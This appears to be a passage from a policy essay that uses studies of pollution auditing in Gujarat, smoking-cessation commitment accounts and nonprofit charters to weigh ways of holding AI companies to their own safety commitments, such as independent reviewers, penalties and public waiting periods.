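The best evidence concerns who judges compliance. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a study of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings.

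Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The legal limit was the same for all the factories, so a precise standard had achieved little while factories chose their own auditors.

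Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and the regulator could punish factories that broke the law. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the result depended on who paid the auditor. Even so, it tested real businesses with money at stake. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all wrote their own commitments and largely judged for themselves whether those commitments applied. Anthropic's trust can now choose when to call in an outside reviewer, but that reviewer can only comment on a decision to continue.

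### Making change expensive

An organisation can also attach a penalty to abandoning a commitment. Xavier Giné and two colleagues tested this approach with smokers in the Philippines in a study published in 2010. They offered smokers a savings account from which they would lose all their money if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Those offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to have stopped smoking than those who were not, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. But only 11 per cent of those offered the account accepted it. Most people who want to stop smoking apparently do not want to lose money if they fail, and companies may be similarly reluctant to accept penalties for breaking their promises.

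The evidence is thinner for organisations. Berlan found that nonprofits with a formal membership reworded their purposes less often, but those nonprofits may differ from others in many ways. The law can make a charity's rules harder to change by requiring a court's consent. A rule can then outlive its usefulness, as the money Beryl Buck left to Marin County shows. If Anthropic had needed such consent to change its thresholds, it might now be stuck with ones that its own scientists cannot apply.

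A waiting period would be a milder option. If a company had to give a year's public notice before weakening a safety commitment, it could still correct a mistake, but it could not rewrite the commitment to suit a product due next month. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI company. Anthropic's rule requires it to publish a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect, and in February 2026 it published a revision that took effect the same day.
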